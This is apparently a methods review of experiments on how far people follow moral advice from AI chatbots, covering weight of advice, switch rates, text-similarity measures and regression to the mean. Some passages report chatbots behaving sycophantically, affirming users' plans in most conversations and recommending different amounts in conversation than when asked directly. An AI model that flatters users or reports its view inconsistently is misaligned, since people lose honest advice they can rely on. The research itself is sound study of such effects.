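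The study recruited its 108 participants through campus posters and word of mouth. Their average age was 37, and 62% had a master's degree or a doctorate. Each judged four dilemmas on sliders from 0 to 100. In one, a junior accountant called Sarah discovers that her boss and mentor has been under-reporting expenses. If she reports him, she will probably lose her job, and if she keeps quiet, the firm will go on misleading people. Participants chose a point between "definitely stay silent" (0) and "definitely report it" (100), rated their confidence, and then entered a chat.

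The chatbot ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-tier model from Anthropic. Its instructions included the participant's first answer and a number to argue for, about 15 or 20 points away. In Sarah's case, it always argued for a number about 20 points higher, so someone who had answered 30 read an argument for about 50. Participants could argue back for as long as they liked or go straight to their final answer. Some participants got a formal, impersonal chatbot, some got a warm one, and some got one that talked about what "we" should make of the problem.

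The mean weight was about 0.20, a shift of 3 or 4 points on the slider. It was 0.194 for the formal chatbot, 0.259 for the warm one and 0.141 for the one that said "we", but these differences were not statistically significant. Most individual scores were near 0 and a much smaller group were near 1, so few were close to the mean, as in Yaniv's study of historical dates.

Tone may still matter despite these results. Judging by the spread of the scores, the true advantage of the warm chatbot over the formal one could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.08 to 0.21, and the upper figure would double the weight. Participants also rated the warm chatbot no warmer than the formal one, possibly because a current model sounds friendly even when instructed not to. They talked to the warm chatbot for longer, with a median of three turns against one for the formal chatbot, but people who talked for longer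 did not give the advice more weight.

Participants with low confidence in their first answers gave the warm chatbot's advice a weight of 0.28 and the formal chatbot's advice a weight of 0.11. The difference was significant by the usual standard, but it was one of about sixteen such comparisons, and chance alone would be expected to produce about one significant result among that many. Oleksa treats it as a hypothesis for further research.

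The choice of dilemma seems to have mattered more than the tone:

| Dilemma | Chatbot's advice relative to first answer | Trials without a score | Weight, formal | Weight, warm | Weight, "we" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should Sarah report her boss? | about 20 higher (report) | 33 of 108 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| How should a carer and his absent sister split an inheritance? | about 15 lower (more evenly) | 0 of 108 | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
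| Should Alex tell a friend about a fiancé's suspected affair? | about 20 lower (stay silent) | 13 of 108 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Should the last intensive-care bed go to an older patient with better odds or a young parent? | about 20 lower (older patient) | 1 of 108 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

On the inheritance, people did not move toward the chatbot's view. Oleksa's explanation is that nearly everyone already agreed that the carer deserved more, so the chatbot was arguing against a consensus. That may be right, but Oleksa also classes the intensive-care case as one on which people largely agreed, and the chatbot had some effect there. With only four dilemmas, almost any feature of the dilemmas could explain the difference. The reported weight would have been about 0.4 if the experiment had used only Sarah's case, and zero if it had used only the inheritance.

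### What went wrong in the Leiden experiment

Thirty-three participants thought that Sarah should definitely report her boss and answered 100, the top of the slider. The chatbot was supposed to recommend about 120 to them but could only recommend 100. Because the advice matched their answer, their weight of advice could not be calculated. Across the four dilemmas, Oleksa lost 47 of 432 trials this way, including 30.6% of those about Sarah.

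Losing these trials biased the sample. Someone who starts at 100 can only stay there or move down, so leaving these people out makes the remaining group look more inclined to move up, toward the advice. People who start just below 100 can distort the mean in the other direction. They have more room to drift down than up, and the advice is so close to their first answer that a small drift away from it gives a large negative score. Oleksa could have kept the lost trials by placing the advice toward the open end of the slider, but then it would always have been in the direction that extreme answers tend to drift anyway.

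The experiment also lacked a no-advice control. The comparison between tones does not need one, because participants were randomly assigned to chatbots. But without one, it is unclear how much of the overall figure of 0.20 is due to the advice. A shift of 3 or 4 points is small enough that some of it could come from people reconsidering a hard case on their own.

In an earlier pilot with 12 people, participants moved away from the advice in about 27% of the 45 scorable trials. The pilot's chatbot never changed its number, and several participants called it stubborn. One wrote, "If you're being stubborn, then I'll be stubborn too." Small random movements would also produce some shifts away from the advice, but the comments suggest that part of this was real resistance. For the main experiment, Oleksa therefore let the chatbot concede up to 5 points, once per dilemma, if a participant raised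 a new consideration that weakened its case. He did not record the chatbot's position at each turn, so nobody can check how often it followed this rule.

Oleksa's chatbot based its advice about Sarah on each participant's first answer, not on a view of its own. It told a participant who had answered 20 that 40 was the most defensible position, and it told a participant who had answered 60 that 80 was. This helps the formula by keeping the distance between answer and advice roughly constant, but it measures how people respond to disagreement tailored to their answer. A chatbot in ordinary use may recommend much the same thing to everyone or, if it is sycophantic, agree with whatever the user already thinks.

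The figure of 0.20 is lower than the average in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis, but weights there varied so much between experiments that the difference is weak evidence that people resist AI advice more on moral questions than on factual ones. To compare the two fairly, an experimenter would have to ask the same people both kinds of question, using the same chatbot and advice about equally far from their initial answers.

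### Other experiments on moral advice

Most other experiments on moral advice from AI are unsuitable for calculating weight of advice, because they don't ask participants for an answer before the advice, don't give the advice as a number, or use too coarse a scale.

Krügel and colleagues asked each person for only one answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. In their first experiment, 633 people imagined, for example, a recruiter who must choose between a friend and a stranger who seems better qualified. An algorithm advised some of them that it was acceptable to hire the friend and others that it was not. Those told it was acceptable leaned 13 points less toward the stranger than those told it was not. When the same advice came from a human advisor, the difference was 16 points, and the gap between algorithm and human was not significant. Because the 13 points compare two groups given opposite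 advice, both groups may have moved less than that from the answers they would have given without advice. A weight of advice can't be calculated from this result, because the study recorded no first answers and the advice was not a number.

*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) studied 62 American military cadets who had spent three months working with either a humanoid robot or a human advisor. The cadets judged a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. They then read a recommendation to minimise total deaths, which favoured the fifth option, and chose again. About half changed their answer, whether the advisor was the robot (20 of 41) or the human (10 of 21).

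The median answer moved from the second option to the third. A cadet who made that move would have covered one of the three steps toward the advice, a weight of 0.33. That figure assumes that each step between options is morally the same size, but the researchers treated the options only as a ranking. They also had no group that chose twice without advice. Wolff's doctoral dissertation at Regensburg also recorded moral decisions before and after AI or human advice, but as choices between two options, which call for other measures.

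AI and human advice had similar effects in all three projects. This matches Zhang's result for academic questions and gives some reason to doubt that people dismiss moral advice simply because a machine wrote it, though it doesn't show how much weight they give that advice.

### Preferring an advisor and following one

Many people say that they would rather not take moral advice from a machine at all. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, measured this preference with dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, an advice column in the *New York Times* by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The AI advice came from GPT-4, which imitated Appiah's style from one example. Each of 642 participants read five dilemmas under one of three conditions:

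| What participants saw | What they chose between | Choices favouring the human |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT | 72.6% |
| Both replies, with their sources | The more useful reply | 53.2% |
| Both replies, without their sources | The more useful reply | 46.3% |

Meincke and colleagues interpret the drop from 72.6% to 53.2% partly as people overcoming a prejudice once they see good advice, but acknowledge that the change in the question's wording may account for some of it. The first group said whom they would like to hear from, while the second judged which of two texts would be more useful to the person who had written in. The last two conditions used the same question and the same replies, so the 7-point gap between them is better evidence that people value advice less when they know it comes from AI.

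The wording of the questions matters. A meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* tries to explain why some studies find a strong preference for human advice and others find none by distinguishing bystanders, who evaluate advice without acting on it, from decision-makers, who must decide whether to follow it. Meincke and colleagues asked their first group to imagine receiving advice, but asked the other two groups for something close to a bystander's verdict.

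None of the three percentages measures how far the replies moved people's judgments, because participants never said what the letter-writer ought to do, either before or after reading them. People can easily prefer one reply even if it moves them no more than the other. Suppose Tom rates Dana's extra shift at 30, and a columnist and a chatbot both recommend 80. Tom finds the columnist's reply more useful, but either reply would have moved him to 50. Ruth starts at 80, picks the chatbot's reply because it expresses her own view so well, and stays at 80. A count of preferences would show Tom favouring the human and Ruth favouring the AI, even though Tom is the only one of the two whose judgment the chatbot could have changed.

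*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants entered a lottery for a real £97 prize and said how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided alone. People rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, by about 0.9 standard deviations in each case. But they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was significant. The evidence for no difference between the chatbot and no advice was weak, so the experiment could have missed an effect of a few pounds.

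One reason for the small effect may be that the chatbot seldom disagreed with users. It affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, and almost never challenged it outright. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly to make the donation decision, it allocated the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with users, however, its suggested donations averaged £36.70, close to the human advisors' £35.90, and in about a third of conversations it suggested no amount.

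Maier and colleagues recorded a first and a final amount for everyone who received advice, but the denominator of the weight is the gap between the first amount and the advised amount, and it is unclear which figure counts as the advice. Suppose someone plans to give £25, talks to the chatbot and settles on £30. If the advice was the £37 that came up in conversation, the weight is 5/12, or 0.42. If it was £97, the model's answer when asked directly, the weight is 5/72, or 0.07.

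## How are the methods adapted when moral judgments are not numbers?

Weight of advice is calculated from three numbers on the same scale: a first answer, a recommendation and a final answer. A conversation with a chatbot about Dana's extra shift may include none of them. Someone may think Dana should turn the shift down, read three paragraphs that gently favor taking it, and then tell a friend that it depends. Researchers can still measure changes in choices, rankings and written answers, but each method loses some of the information in the ratio.

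### Either-or choices

Suppose participants must choose between "keep the promise" (0) and "take the shift" (1). The usual formula still works when the advice opposes the first answer. The weight is 0 for anyone who stays put and 1 for anyone who changes sides. As before, there is no score when the advice agrees with the first answer. The average weight is therefore the same thing as the switch rate:

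switch rate = people who change to the advised option / people whose first answer the advice opposed.

Researchers can easily use the wrong denominator when measuring how often advice changes people's answers. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of people making predictions with advice from several AI systems, reports an agreement fraction (the share of final answers that match the AI's) and a switch fraction (the share of cases in which people changed their answer to match the AI's). Suppose 100 people judge Dana's case, and 70 of them already think she should keep her promise. A chatbot then tells all 100 that she should, and six of the other 30 change their answer to agree. The agreement fraction is 76%, although 70 of those 76 people agreed before they received the advice. The six who switched are 6% of all participants but 20% of the 30 who initially disagreed and so could switch.

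In the fourth study of the dissertation *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) measured whether people switched their choices in moral dilemmas after reading advice. The 358 participants, mostly students, judged two sacrificial dilemmas and two everyday ones, about helping a neighbour and giving money to a homeless man. They chose an option, read two sentences of advice, and then used a slider from 1 to 101 to rate how likely they were to make the same choice again. Wolff counted a switch if the slider ended up on the other side of the midpoint. The advice was randomly assigned to agree or disagree with the participant's choice, and to be labelled as coming from ChatGPT or an earlier participant. The wording was the same under both labels.

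These are the switch rates after opposing advice:

| Dilemma | After deontological or altruistic advice | After utilitarian or egoistic advice |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge (push one person to stop the trolley) | 10 of 31 (32%) | 5 of 103 (5%) |
| Lever (divert the trolley) | 7 of 52 (13%) | 12 of 91 (13%) |
| Neighbour | 17 of 48 (35%) | 11 of 97 (11%) |
| Homeless man | 14 of 57 (25%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |

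People switched in 85 of 569 cases, or 15%. The rate was 17% for advice labeled as human and 13% for advice labeled as AI, but the difference was not significant. Only how helpful people found the advice predicted switching, and they may have called it helpful because they had just followed it.

Wolff concludes that people accept advice more readily when it points toward what society approves of. The everyday dilemmas fit this well, since 31 of 105 people switched to the altruistic option and only 20 of 187 to the egoistic one. The sacrificial dilemmas fit it less well. Across both, 17 people switched to the deontological option and 17 to the utilitarian one. The rates differ (20% against 9%) only because far fewer people had first chosen the utilitarian option. We would also expect equal numbers to switch in each direction if people wavered at random and the overall split stayed the same.

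Comparing opposing advice with agreeing advice helps to remove this wavering:

net switch rate = switch rate after opposing advice − rate of change after agreeing advice.

In the everyday dilemmas, Wolff's statistical model estimates that people who had chosen the egoistic option switched 24% of the time after opposing advice and 7% of the time after agreeing advice, a net rate of 17 percentage points. For people who had chosen the altruistic option, the figures were 5% and 3%, a net rate of 2 points. A test of whether advice affected the two groups differently was not significant. The model is little use for the sacrificial dilemmas, because it estimates that opposing advice had about a 0.3% chance of making a utilitarian switch, when 17 of 83 (20%) did.

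Because participants receive agreeing or opposing advice at random, ordinary wavering should be equally common in both groups and cancel out. However, agreeing advice may steady people who would otherwise have changed their minds, in which case some of the 17-point difference comes from that steadying rather than from the pull of the opposing advice.

### Movement that stops short of a switch

Switch rates also miss any movement that doesn't cross the line between yes and no. If Ines moves from 10 to 45 on the acceptability slider and Karl moves from 48 to 52, a yes-or-no question records no change for Ines and a complete change for Karl. The same shift in opinion can therefore produce very different switch rates, depending on how many people start near the middle. Only 5% of those who refused to push the man off the footbridge switched after utilitarian advice. The advice may have hardly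 affected them, or it may have moved them some way from a starting point very far from the line.

Wolff tried to detect this hidden movement with the slider, and reports that people's ratings shifted toward the advice even when they did not switch. The data cannot show this, because nobody used the slider before reading the advice. In the everyday dilemmas, where a high score meant an egoistic answer, people averaged about 20 after egoistic advice and about 65 after altruistic advice. But these averages cover only people whose advice opposed their initial choice, so everyone who read egoistic advice had first chosen the altruistic option, and vice versa. Most of them had stayed on their original side. In the discussion, Wolff sometimes treats low scores as egoistic instead. That can't be right, because it would put the average altruist near the egoistic extreme after advice that only about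 one in ten followed.

A better approach is to ask for a choice and a confidence rating both before and after the advice, and to combine them:

signed confidence = + confidence for "take the shift", or − confidence for "keep the promise".

If confidence that Dana should keep her promise is scored as a negative number, someone who goes from 90% sure to 60% sure moves from −90 to −60. That person has moved 30 points toward the advice to take the shift, but the switch rate doesn't capture this because they still think Dana should keep her promise.

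Confidence is different from moral strength, though. A person can be completely sure that taking the shift would be slightly wrong, or quite unsure whether it would be terrible. Someone who becomes less confident may also have learned that the case is complicated without moving toward the other side's view. It therefore seems wise to report changes in confidence separately from switches, as *More Isn't Always Better* does, even if one also combines them.

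Another option is to count any change in a numerical answer. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) calls this activation, and calculates weight of advice separately for the people who changed their answers. AI advice changed between 34% and 54.5% of answers, depending on the task. Comparing these figures with Wolff's 15% does not show that people resist moral advice, because a change of any size is a much lower threshold than a change of sides.

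None of these measures shows why a judgment changed. Someone who stops endorsing the footbridge killing may have come to care more about the rule against killing or less about the number of lives saved. Estimating the two separately requires a set of dilemmas and a technique called process dissociation.

### Ordered options

When people have more than two options, some of the partial movement becomes visible. In *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 cadets chose among five options, from saving all the civilians (option 1) to saving all the soldiers (option 5), and most started with one of the three compromises. Thirty changed their answer after an advisor recommended minimising total deaths, which favoured option 5. The same advisor then recommended minimising civilian deaths, which favoured option 1, and 28 of those 30 changed again, with 16 returning to their original answer.

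Only one cadet in the whole study ended closer to option 5 than they had started, so at least 13 of the other 14 must have ended closer to option 1, where the latest advice pointed. These cadets had gone past their starting point in the opposite direction from the first recommendation, rather than keeping part of it. This counts against the researchers' suggestion that the 14 had integrated the advice into a lasting new position.

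The reason is unclear. Every cadet received the two recommendations in the same order, and the second was closer to what most of them had initially thought. They may have been returning to their own view, following the latest recommendation, or guessing that a repeated question called for a new answer. Without a no-advice control, we can't tell how much of this was drift.

Whether the advisor was a robot or a human made as little difference to the second shift as to the first. With the robot, 18 of 20 cadets shifted again, and with the human, 10 of 10 did. The rates for the first shift were almost equal, but only 21 cadets had a human advisor. With groups this small, the true difference in the first shift could plausibly be as large as 25 percentage points in either direction.

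How should we score this kind of movement? The method that assumes least is to count directions:

net movement = (people who moved toward the advice − people who moved away) / everyone.

Between their first and final answers, 19 of the cadets moved toward protecting civilians and one moved away, so the net movement was 18/62, or 0.29. This measure uses only the order of the options, but it counts a move of one step as much as a move of four.

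*Robots in the moral loop* instead uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks all the changes by size, ignoring their direction, and then compares the total rank of the changes in each direction. It gives larger moves more weight, but it assumes that we can compare the sizes of steps in different parts of the scale. This assumption is doubtful for the cadets' options. Total deaths were about 6 million under options 1 and 2, 5 million under options 3 and 4, and 4 million under option 5. Moving from option 2 to option 3 is one of the three steps to option 5, but it achieves half the reduction in total deaths, which the advisor first wanted to minimise. Moving from option 3 to option 4 covers half the remaining steps but leaves total deaths unchanged.

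A common compromise is ordered logistic regression, which estimates the spacing of the options from the answers:

log odds of choosing an option above k = effect of advice − threshold for k.

Ordered logistic regression gives each boundary between neighbouring options its own threshold, so the gaps can be unequal. It estimates how much advice raises the odds of a higher answer, and researchers can include the first answer as another predictor. The model allows for partial movement towards the advice. But its result is an odds ratio, not a share of the distance to the advice, so we can't compare it with the average weight of 0.39 for mostly factual questions.

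### Advice in words, answers on a slider

A slider turns a participant's moral judgment into a number, but it does not assign a number to the advice. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, as promised, or to a stranger online for $300. Participants answered on a slider from −50 (the egoistic option) to 50 (the altruistic option). In an experiment on whether the reasons in AI advice matter, participants then read egoistic advice, such as a recommendation to "pursue the choice where you sell the laptop for more money". In the groups whose advice gave sensible reasons or no reasons, the mean answer fell from 25.3 to 16.9.

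That is a shift of 8.4 points, but to turn it into a weight we need to know where the advice was on the slider:

implied weight = (16.9 − 25.3) / (location of advice − 25.3).

| What the advice means | Location | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely sell to the stranger | −50 | 0.11 |
| On balance, sell to the stranger | −25 | 0.17 |
| It could go either way | 0 | 0.33 |

The last reading is hard to reconcile with a plain recommendation, but a chatbot's hedged answer might well mean something close to it. So the same data could show that people largely ignored the advice or that they gave it about as much weight as people usually give a stranger's estimate of a date.

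These weights are also calculated from the average answer, not averaged across individuals. The first answers were so spread out (a standard deviation of 31.5 points, with a maximum of 50) that some participants must have started on the egoistic side. If the advice meant −25, someone who moved from −40 to −45 started beyond it and would count as moving away from it, even though the advice had probably encouraged them.

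The simplest solution is to put a number in the advice, as Oleksa did with the chatbot in Leiden. This gives the advice a definite position on the slider but changes what we are studying, because friends and chatbots rarely say that breaking a promise is 70 points acceptable. Researchers could instead leave the advice in words and ask the AI system afterwards where its recommendation falls. But the system may give a different answer when asked directly, as ChatGPT did in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues.

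Independent raters seem a better choice. People who take no other part in the experiment read the advice and mark the point on the slider that they think it recommends. The researcher uses the average and should also report how much the raters disagree. If the raters put the laptop advice at −35 on average, and most put it between −45 and −25, the weight would be about 0.14, with a range of 0.12 to 0.17. That would be precise enough for most purposes.

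Researchers could also ask the participants themselves to place the advice on the scale. This measures the advice as they understood it, which is useful because people may understand the same words quite differently. But their reactions can affect where they place it. Someone who finds the laptop advice outrageous may remember it as more extreme than it was, which increases the denominator and makes the person seem even less influenced. Researchers should ask only after the final answer, so that the question doesn't draw extra attention to the advice.

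Some questions can be answered without knowing where the advice lies on the scale. Suppose two groups with the same average first answer read identical advice, one with an AI label and the other with a human label, and their averages move 4 and 8 points. The human label doubled the weight of advice, because both shifts are divided by the same distance. This comparison requires identical wording, since differently worded advice may lie at different points on the scale. A chatbot that writes "you might consider selling online" and one that writes "you should sell online" may move people the same number of points but have different weights.

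### Free text

When people ask for moral advice outside an experiment, they mostly write and read sentences. A text version of movement toward advice might be

text movement = similarity of final answer to advice − similarity of first answer to advice.

There are several ways to measure similarity. Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in at least one. Other methods use embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar content get similar lists. These methods usually compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

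Neither measure was designed to detect which verdict an answer reaches. "Dana should keep her promise to her friend" and "Dana should not keep her promise to her friend" are opposite verdicts, but they share seven of their eight distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.88. "It would be wrong to let a friend down for money" agrees with the first sentence, but their similarity is only 0.13. Embeddings capture paraphrase better, but they can still rate two opposite answers about Dana as similar because both are about a friend, a promise and an extra shift.

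Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, measured how much similarity comes from a shared topic alone. They asked 47 people to write two responses to a short story, one with an AI suggestion on the screen and one without. They compared every response with the suggestion for that task, even if the writer had never seen it. The average cosine similarity was 0.676 for those who saw the suggestion and 0.642 for those who did not, which was not a significant difference. Almost all of the seemingly high score therefore occurred without any influence from the suggestion. Differences were somewhat clearer in shared words, grammatical structure and emotional tone, mainly when the suggestion was a complete answer rather than a list of points.

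Of the 47 participants, 37 said they had used the suggestion. More of them mentioned taking direction from it (22) than wording (10). This is a problem for automatic measures, which detect borrowed wording much more easily than a borrowed line of thought. The self-reports also have a weakness, because one researcher sorted them into categories and Welzel and Vincent did not measure whether a second person would sort them the same way.

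Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, used a stricter comparison. Participants wrote advice to people with real dilemmas, for instance about whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wanted to stay. Before writing, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything. Rahman and colleagues then calculated

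overlap = different phrases in the advice that also occur in the AI's messages / different phrases in the advice.

They did this for the messages the writer had received, and again for messages another participant had received from the same model about the same dilemma. Subtracting the second figure from the first removes whatever the model tends to tell everybody. After this subtraction, people's advice still kept words and meaning from their own conversations.

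Even so, the words may not have come from the AI. If a participant tells the chatbot that the couple could try living apart for a year, the chatbot will probably repeat the idea, and it will then seem to have supplied it. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) deals with this by checking the user's own prompts. It divides the final text into short passages, looks for close matches in what the AI wrote earlier, and discards any match that the user had already put in the prompt. The score is

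AI share = length of the remaining matched passages / length of the final text.

*Mind the Gap!* (2025), another study of writing with AI, averages the similarity between each AI-written passage and the finished text, giving longer passages more weight. These scores may be good measures of how much AI contributed to a text, but they don't measure how far it moved the writer's judgment. Someone who had already decided that Dana should keep her promise might let a chatbot draft the whole message to her. Rahman and colleagues did not score which option the participants' advice favoured, so their overlap figures can't show whether the chatbots made anyone more inclined to recommend the job.

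Rahman and colleagues' check on the measure was also rather easy to pass. They took advice from another 50 participants, who had read a fixed AI-written passage instead of having a conversation, and compared it with that passage and with a passage about a different dilemma. Advice about a job will resemble a passage about the same job whether or not the passage influenced it. A harder test would use two passages that support opposite options in the same dilemma, and check whether the measure shows which one each person had read.

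Human coding comes closer to the judgment itself. In the cadet study, two people independently read 101 explanations that cadets had written after the two recommendations, and marked which of four themes each one mentioned. The share that appealed to minimising total deaths fell from 49% after the first recommendation to 22% after the second, and the share that appealed to protecting civilians rose from 33% to 57%. Researchers usually measure agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa:

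kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two coders agree on 90% of texts and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.75. In the cadet study it was 0.87, which is high. This shows that the coders read the explanations in the same way, but the explanations may not reveal what changed the cadets' minds. The cadets also did not explain their choices before the first recommendation, so we cannot tell how much that recommendation changed their reasons.

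Leaving something out of the advice is another way to trace its influence. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, had people plan events such as a dinner party, with the option of using advice from GPT-4. They measured reliance by how similar the finished plan was to the advice, without a first draft for comparison. They had also removed one important step from each piece of advice, and people who relied on the advice tended to miss that step. An experimenter could do the same with Dana's case by giving some participants advice that leaves out how badly her friend needs the help. If they bring up that need less often than people who read no advice, the advice has probably narrowed what they considered. Coders would only have to check the answers for that one point.

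To calculate an actual weight of advice from free text, researchers would need raters to place the first answer, the advice and the final answer on the same slider, reading them in random order and without knowing which is which. Participants could also place their own answers, which would show whether the raters had understood them. Rating errors would add noise to the measure. If a rater is off by 10 points on the final answer and the advice is 20 points from the first answer, the weight is off by 0.5. One person's score would then mean very little, but an average over several hundred people could still be informative.

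## What comparisons are needed to show that the advice caused the shift?

Suppose Nora rates Dana's extra shift at 80, reads a chatbot's recommendation of 60, and ends at 75. Her weight of advice is 0.25, an ordinary figure for someone who discounts advice. But suppose also that if we asked Nora about the case on many different days, her answers would average 75, and that she happened to answer high the first time. Our best prediction for her second answer is then 75, even if she ignores the chatbot completely. With no influence at all, her expected score is

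(75 − 80) / (60 − 80) = 0.25.

This is regression to the mean. An unusually high or low answer is partly due to chance, so the next answer will probably be closer to the person's usual one. If the chatbot had recommended 100, the same drift would have produced a score of −0.25. If an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether the advice is 20 points above or below each first answer, the scores of people like Nora will therefore average zero, as long as nobody clips negative scores to zero.

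The errors stop cancelling out when the direction of the advice depends on the first answer, as it must near the ends of a slider. The direction also depends on the first answer when an AI system recommends 60 to everyone. People who started above 60 are then advised to go lower and people who started below 60 to go higher, and many of them would have moved that way without the advice.

### Conforming to ratings that nobody saw

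Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology studies*, deliberately created the illusion of conformity to ratings that nobody had seen. Thirteen students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces from 1 to 8. After each rating, a computer chose a "group rating" up to three points higher or lower, and the researchers told the students that it was on the screen but that they would not be able to see it. Half an hour later the students rated the faces again, and by the usual analysis they had moved toward the group ratings. Faces with high first ratings had mostly received lower group ratings, because the scale left little room above them, and the students' own ratings of those faces then fell through regression to the mean. The apparent conformity disappeared once the analysis took the first rating into account.

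Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, asked whether any real influence remains in experiments of this kind. They showed the group ratings to half of their 54 participants and hid them from the other half. Both halves seemed to conform, but those who saw the ratings did so more. In the group that saw nothing, a first rating one point above a person's own average tended to fall by 0.374 points the second time. Schnuerch and colleagues used this figure to correct the other group's results:

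corrected change = observed change + 0.374 × (first rating − person's average rating).

If someone rates a face 2 points above their average and later lowers the rating by 1 point, about 0.75 of that point is expected drift and only 0.25 counts as influence. Correcting for this drift cut the average conformity score, which is based on the correlation between the group's disagreement and the person's change, from 0.235 to 0.100. Drift accounted for more than half of the apparent influence, but some influence remained. The method assumes that people drift equally with and without feedback, which is plausible but untested.

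Moral judgments, too, can change without advice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had 288 people judge six sacrificial dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart, with no advice in between. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed, by an average of 1.93 points, and 14% crossed the midpoint. For the footbridge dilemma, 48% changed and 10% crossed the midpoint. By comparison, 15% of people in Wolff's fourth study switched after advice that opposed their choice.

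The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. If the answers are equally spread out both times, a person's expected second answer is 66% as far from the group's average as their first. So if a chatbot had recommended the average answer to everybody between the two sessions, and everybody had ignored it, their expected weight of advice would still be 1 − 0.66, or 0.34, about the same as the usual figure of a third.

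Most advice experiments ask for the second answer within minutes, when people can still remember the first, so drift probably accounts for much less of their results. To measure how much it accounts for, an experimenter needs a no-advice control group that answers the same question twice, with the same delay between answers.

effect of advice = average change with advice − average change without advice

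### Second thoughts, good manners and stubbornness

A no-advice control also accounts for second thoughts. Second thoughts can change everyone's answers in the same direction, whereas regression to the mean moves high answers down and low answers up, leaving the group's average roughly where it was. On a second reading, for example, many people might notice that Dana's friend has nobody else to help with the move, and think worse of the extra shift. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's figures include both kinds of change.

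Two other pressures are harder to remove. A participant who answers a question, reads advice and sees the same question again can easily guess what the experiment is about. Some will revise their answer because they think the experimenter expects it (a demand effect). Others will keep their answer because they dislike contradicting what they just said (a consistency effect). The no-advice control doesn't remove either effect, because that group has no recommendation to follow or resist.

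Political scientists have tested whether asking for people's opinions before a message, as well as after it, changes the message's effect. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found no significant difference between experiments with and without the earlier question. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated the comparison in six experiments with 13,163 American adults, on subjects such as foreign aid and genetically modified food, and chose at random who got the earlier question. Messages had a slightly but consistently smaller effect on people who had already given an opinion.

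A desire to stay consistent would push the results in that direction, making the effects smaller, whereas eagerness to please would make them larger. But the comparison shows only the net effect of asking twice, so a larger consistency effect could mask a sizeable demand effect. The early question may also have started people thinking about the subject before they read the message. At least some participants were not consciously trying to be consistent or to please. Jordan and colleagues report that in one of Clifford and colleagues' experiments, many students whose answers had changed believed that their opinions had not.

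Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most cases, because it makes estimates much more precise. An experimenter needs about 1,000 people to reliably detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations when asking once, but 200 to 600 when asking twice. Both pressures may be stronger in experiments on moral advice, since these usually present the second question openly as a chance to revise the first answer. An experimenter can check for them by asking only half the participants for a first judgment.

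### Skipping the first judgment

Another approach drops the first judgment altogether. The experimenter randomly gives some people advice for an option and others advice against it, and asks everyone once. The difference between the two groups' answers is the directional contrast. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the advice, so regression to the mean can't produce a difference between them, and nobody has an earlier answer to defend. (Demand effects remain, because each group can still guess which answer would please.)

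To see what the contrast measures, consider a yes-or-no question. People fall into four types, according to what they would answer under each kind of advice:

| Type | If advised for the option | If advised against it |
|---|---|---|
| Always approves | Yes | Yes |
| Never approves | No | No |
| Follows the advice | Yes | No |
| Does the opposite | No | Yes |

Among people advised for the option, those who approve are the ones who always approve and the ones who follow advice. Among people advised against it, those who approve are the ones who always approve and the ones who do the opposite. When we subtract one group's approval rate from the other's, the people who always approve cancel out:

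directional contrast = share who follow the advice − share who do the opposite.

A contrast of zero may therefore mean that nobody reacted to the advice, or that 20% followed it and another 20% defied it.

The best-known early experiment is reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023). Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it in various wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its replies sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it, so the researchers had real advice on both sides. Each participant then read one of these replies along with a trolley dilemma and gave a verdict. Some were told that the reply came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a "moral advisor".

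The results for the footbridge dilemma, with percentages from the same team's follow-up, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, were dramatic:

| Named source | Approved after advice for the sacrifice | Approved after advice against it | Directional contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| Moral advisor | 72% | 17% | 55 points |

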